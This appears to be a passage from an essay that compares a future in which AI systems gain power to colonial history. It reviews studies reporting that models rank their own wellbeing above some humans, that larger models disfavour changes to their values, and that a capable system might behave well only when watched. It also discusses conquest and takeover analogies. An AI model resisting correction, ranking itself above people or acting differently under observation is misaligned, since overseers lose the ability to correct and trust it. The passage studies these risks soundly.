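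Keeping standing is usually easier than gaining it, because a member keeps its place until somebody acts against it, while an outsider has to persuade the members to act. Even very weak African states, for example, kept their borders after independence. Courts, contracts and payment systems are set up for human owners and voters. AI systems that took over this work gradually would inherit arrangements that count humans by default, and changing those arrangements would take effort.

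### How members have lost their places

The Republic of China helped found the United Nations and had a permanent seat on the Security Council. Its government lost a civil war in 1949 and was left with little more than Taiwan, but it kept the seat until October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the People's Republic by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. Many of the states in the majority had still been colonies in 1945, so newer members, voting under rules the founders had set, helped to remove a founder.

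Humans could run a similar risk if they gave AI systems votes. Companies can copy a system quickly, so a rule of one vote per system could put humans in the minority much faster than the admissions of 1960 changed the General Assembly. Denying AI systems the vote would protect humans only while the systems obeyed the law.

Ethiopia's case is more worrying, because membership in the League of Nations failed to protect it even though the rules had not changed. Ethiopia joined in 1923, and Italy invaded it in 1935. The League imposed sanctions that left out oil, then lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had annexed the country. The other members knew their obligations to Ethiopia, but the main powers did not want a war with Italy. British forces helped drive the Italians out in 1941, when Britain was already at war with Italy.

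### What models learn from human writing

A large language model is first trained to predict text, most of it written by people. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Colonial officials learned far fewer of their values from the people they ruled. If human writing conveys that people matter, AI systems may learn this before they have any power.

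Models can also learn less welcome habits from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did. This suggests that models can learn to divide the world into "we" and "they", and that further training may weaken the habit. It does not show that a model would treat AI systems as "we" and humans as "they".

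### Whether models favour text by other models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for something closer to discrimination against humans. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then saw pairs of human and model descriptions, in both orders, and chose which item to recommend. They were not told who wrote the descriptions. A few human judges made the same choice for pairs with text by two of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

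| Items | GPT-4's text: chosen by humans | GPT-4's text: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by humans | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human judges matter because the AI-written descriptions might be better. But there were only 13 judges, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part preliminary. Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this habit would hide a preference for AI text more than create one. For example, a model that chose the first description regardless of content 80 per cent of the time, and the AI text in 90 per cent of the remaining choices, would choose the AI text only 58 per cent of the time overall.

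Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reproduced the published figures from 21,828 valid choices, then tested whether each model favoured its own text more than the general taste for AI writing would predict. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data therefore do not establish that there was any advantage, though they would probably have revealed one of 3.4 points or more. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company as well as a university, but others can check the counts he used because they are public.

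A preference for AI-written text that all the models share could be harder on people than a preference by each model for its own text, because people could not escape it by switching to a rival model. However, anyone with access to a language model can adopt its style, at a price Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". This makes the bias more like the standard of civilization than a racial bar. Japan could remodel its courts to meet that standard, and a job applicant can have a model rewrite a letter. But Laurito and colleagues warn that companies might one day reserve the best models for their own agents, in which case people could not buy access to them. The five models tested are several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

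### How models rank human and AI interests

The experiment on AI-written text measured a taste in prose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked more directly what models value. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and told them to choose one. They then gave each outcome a score, or utility, that best fitted a model's choices. The chance of choosing x over y is

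P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much that score varies, and Φ is the standard function that converts the result into a probability. Equal averages give a probability of 50 per cent. If the gap between the averages equals the square root below it, the probability is about 84 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted the value a model places on N units of a good to a curve of the form a · ln(N) + b, which let them compare different quantities of two goods. If a is the same for both goods, the quantities that the model values equally are in the ratio e^(gap in b ÷ a). In the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives equaled one Japanese life, the ratio that a gap of 2.3 times a would give. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. More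 capable models generally ranked gaining power by force lower than less capable ones did, which is more reassuring.

Ratios of this kind change easily. If the gap rises from 2.3 to 3 times a, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes, but had the models choose during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But when they calculated exchange rates as the ratio of two outcomes' scores, the median pair's largest rate across settings was 2.47 times its smallest.

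Rankings of human lives were among the least stable. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether the model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user expected. Either way, GPT-4o's ranking of itself above some humans is weak evidence of a settled preference. A reassuring answer in one setting is equally weak evidence that a model would give humans the same weight in another.

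### Whether stated values govern conduct

Even a stable ranking might not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes by preference for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94 per cent of choices not used to build them. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

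Language models that could not see the promises judged the entries. They chose the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could do better, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries written without one.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or rankings may affect what a model chooses more than how well it writes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. In another of Zhou and Ackerman's tests, entries that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that named no cause. Some objection to harm therefore seems to have affected the models' work,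 perhaps because companies had trained them to refuse harmful requests.

People's stated values can also fail to govern their conduct, as with the Dutch, who fought to recover Indonesia after endorsing the Atlantic Charter.

### How norms spread among AI systems

Even if most AI systems counted humans, that norm would still have to last as the systems interacted with each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how groups of language models adopt conventions. They usually used 24 copies of one model and paired them at random. In each round, the two copies in a pair each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. A copy could see its last five rounds, but the instructions did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole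 group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

Groups favoured particular letters even when single copies with no memory showed no preference, so testing one system at a time may miss what a group will come to do.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had agreed on one of two letters and added agents that always used the other. A similar experiment with people had found that about 25 per cent of a group could overturn a convention. Among the models, the share ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without any such agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that, as groups grow, the share needed approaches a value that a mathematical model predicts.

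The copies gave up nothing by adopting a letter, and they gained only by matching. Regard for humans may require a system to give up resources, which would give other systems a reason besides fitting in to abandon that regard. But developers could train it into every copy, and a few agents that always respected humans might lead the others to do so again. Each of Ashery and colleagues' groups used a single model, so the results do not show how groups of different models would behave. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), social simulations with language models are also still unreliable, because the agents can behave inconsistently.

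### Regard without need

Thompson uses a model to examine whether trade could protect humans from an AI system that gives their welfare no weight. A more hopeful argument is that a system might give it some weight, since intelligence does not require selfish aims. People care for infants and for the dying without expecting repayment. If training gave a system real concern for humans, it would have a reason to preserve that concern, because losing it would lead to outcomes it now considers bad. Even weak concern might be enough if the system were so rich that providing for all of humanity took only a thousandth of its resources.

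Some well-known people have proposed giving AI systems this kind of concern. Lobo reports in *The Silicon Conquistadors* that Henry Kissinger and his co-authors wanted the values built into AI to include "a special regard for humanity". The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has suggested giving them something like a maternal instinct, since a mother wants her baby to thrive even though she is far more intelligent and the baby largely controls her.

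Lobo objects that maternal care could become "benign colonialism", citing boarding schools in Canada and Australia that tried to replace Indigenous children's culture. The League's Mandates Commission was similarly protective of Samoans. An AI system could keep humans healthy and comfortable while making every important decision for them. They would then be wards who had lost their standing, even though the system cared about them. To preserve that standing, the system would have to respect people's choices, including some it thought were mistakes.

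The hopeful argument also depends on the training having worked. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models ranked changes to their values lower than smaller models did. That preference could protect a real concern for humans or, equally, a defect that people wanted to correct. Competition is also a problem, because a system that used even a thousandth of its resources on humans might lose a close contest with one that used none.

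### Conquest as an analogy

Kissinger and his co-authors, whom Lobo quotes, also compared AI's arrival to that of the conquistadors. The Spanish conquests show that a large population is not enough to protect a society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. But he had many thousands of Indigenous allies who wanted to end Aztec power, and smallpox had killed much of the city's population. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru while a civil war was dividing the Inca Empire. Human governments or companies that enlisted AI systems against one another could make a mistake similar to that of Cortés's allies, who later came under Spanish rule themselves.

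In other ways the analogy makes AI look too dangerous. The Aztecs had no part in forming the conquistadors' aims, whereas people build and train AI systems and can still switch them off. The East India Company may be a closer parallel, seen from Britain's side. The Crown chartered it to trade, it acquired an army and an empire, and Parliament ended its rule in 1858. Writers looking for precedents are also more likely to remember Cortés than the Norse settlers who gave up on North America. Europeans traded along the African coast for about four centuries before they conquered most of the interior.

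The analogy can also make AI look too safe. Conquerors usually needed local people for food, labour or taxes, and an AI system might not. Conquered peoples could acquire their rulers' weapons and use their rulers' principles to argue against colonial rule. If an AI system's advantage were its intelligence, humans might have no equivalent to the rifles Ethiopia bought before Adwa, unless they could rely on other AI systems.

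### What would count as evidence

In *The Black Cloud*, a 1957 novel by Fred Hoyle that Lobo discusses, an immensely intelligent cloud reaches Earth. One character thinks it might spare humanity as a person might avoid stepping on a beetle that asked them not to. But stepping around a beetle takes almost no effort. To find out whether an AI system's regard for humans would last, we would need to see what it does when that regard requires a large sacrifice and nobody can penalize it for ignoring humans.

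| What a test would need | Explanation it would help rule out |
|---|---|
| The system gives up something it is otherwise pursuing | Considering people cost it nothing |
| The people affected cannot reward it, punish it or find out | It expected trade or feared punishment |
| Its instructions do not mention their welfare | It was only following orders |
| It behaves the same way in different tasks, and among agents pressing it to do otherwise | The result came from one unusual setting |

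Researchers could test an AI agent that manages cooling water for a data centre and can finish its work sooner by drawing down an aquifer. In one version of the test the aquifer supplies a village, and in the other nobody uses it. As in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the two versions should differ in nothing else, and researchers should check separately that the agent understands the effect on the villagers. They could then vary the delay caused by sparing the aquifer from 1 to 50 per cent, and the chance of discovery from 90 per cent to almost nothing. If the agent protected the village only when discovery was likely, it would be responding to leverage. If it accepted a 10 per cent delay regardless of the chance of discovery, that would be much better evidence of regard for the villagers.

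A capable system might recognize a test and behave well because it expected to be watched. Records of ordinary work could help, if they included cases where the system had no reason to suspect a test. Researchers could also look inside the system, much as historians read cabinet papers. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict a model's rankings from its internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. Researchers would still have to show that these rankings affect what the model does. They would also have to extrapolate from systems that humans can shut down to systems that humans cannot.
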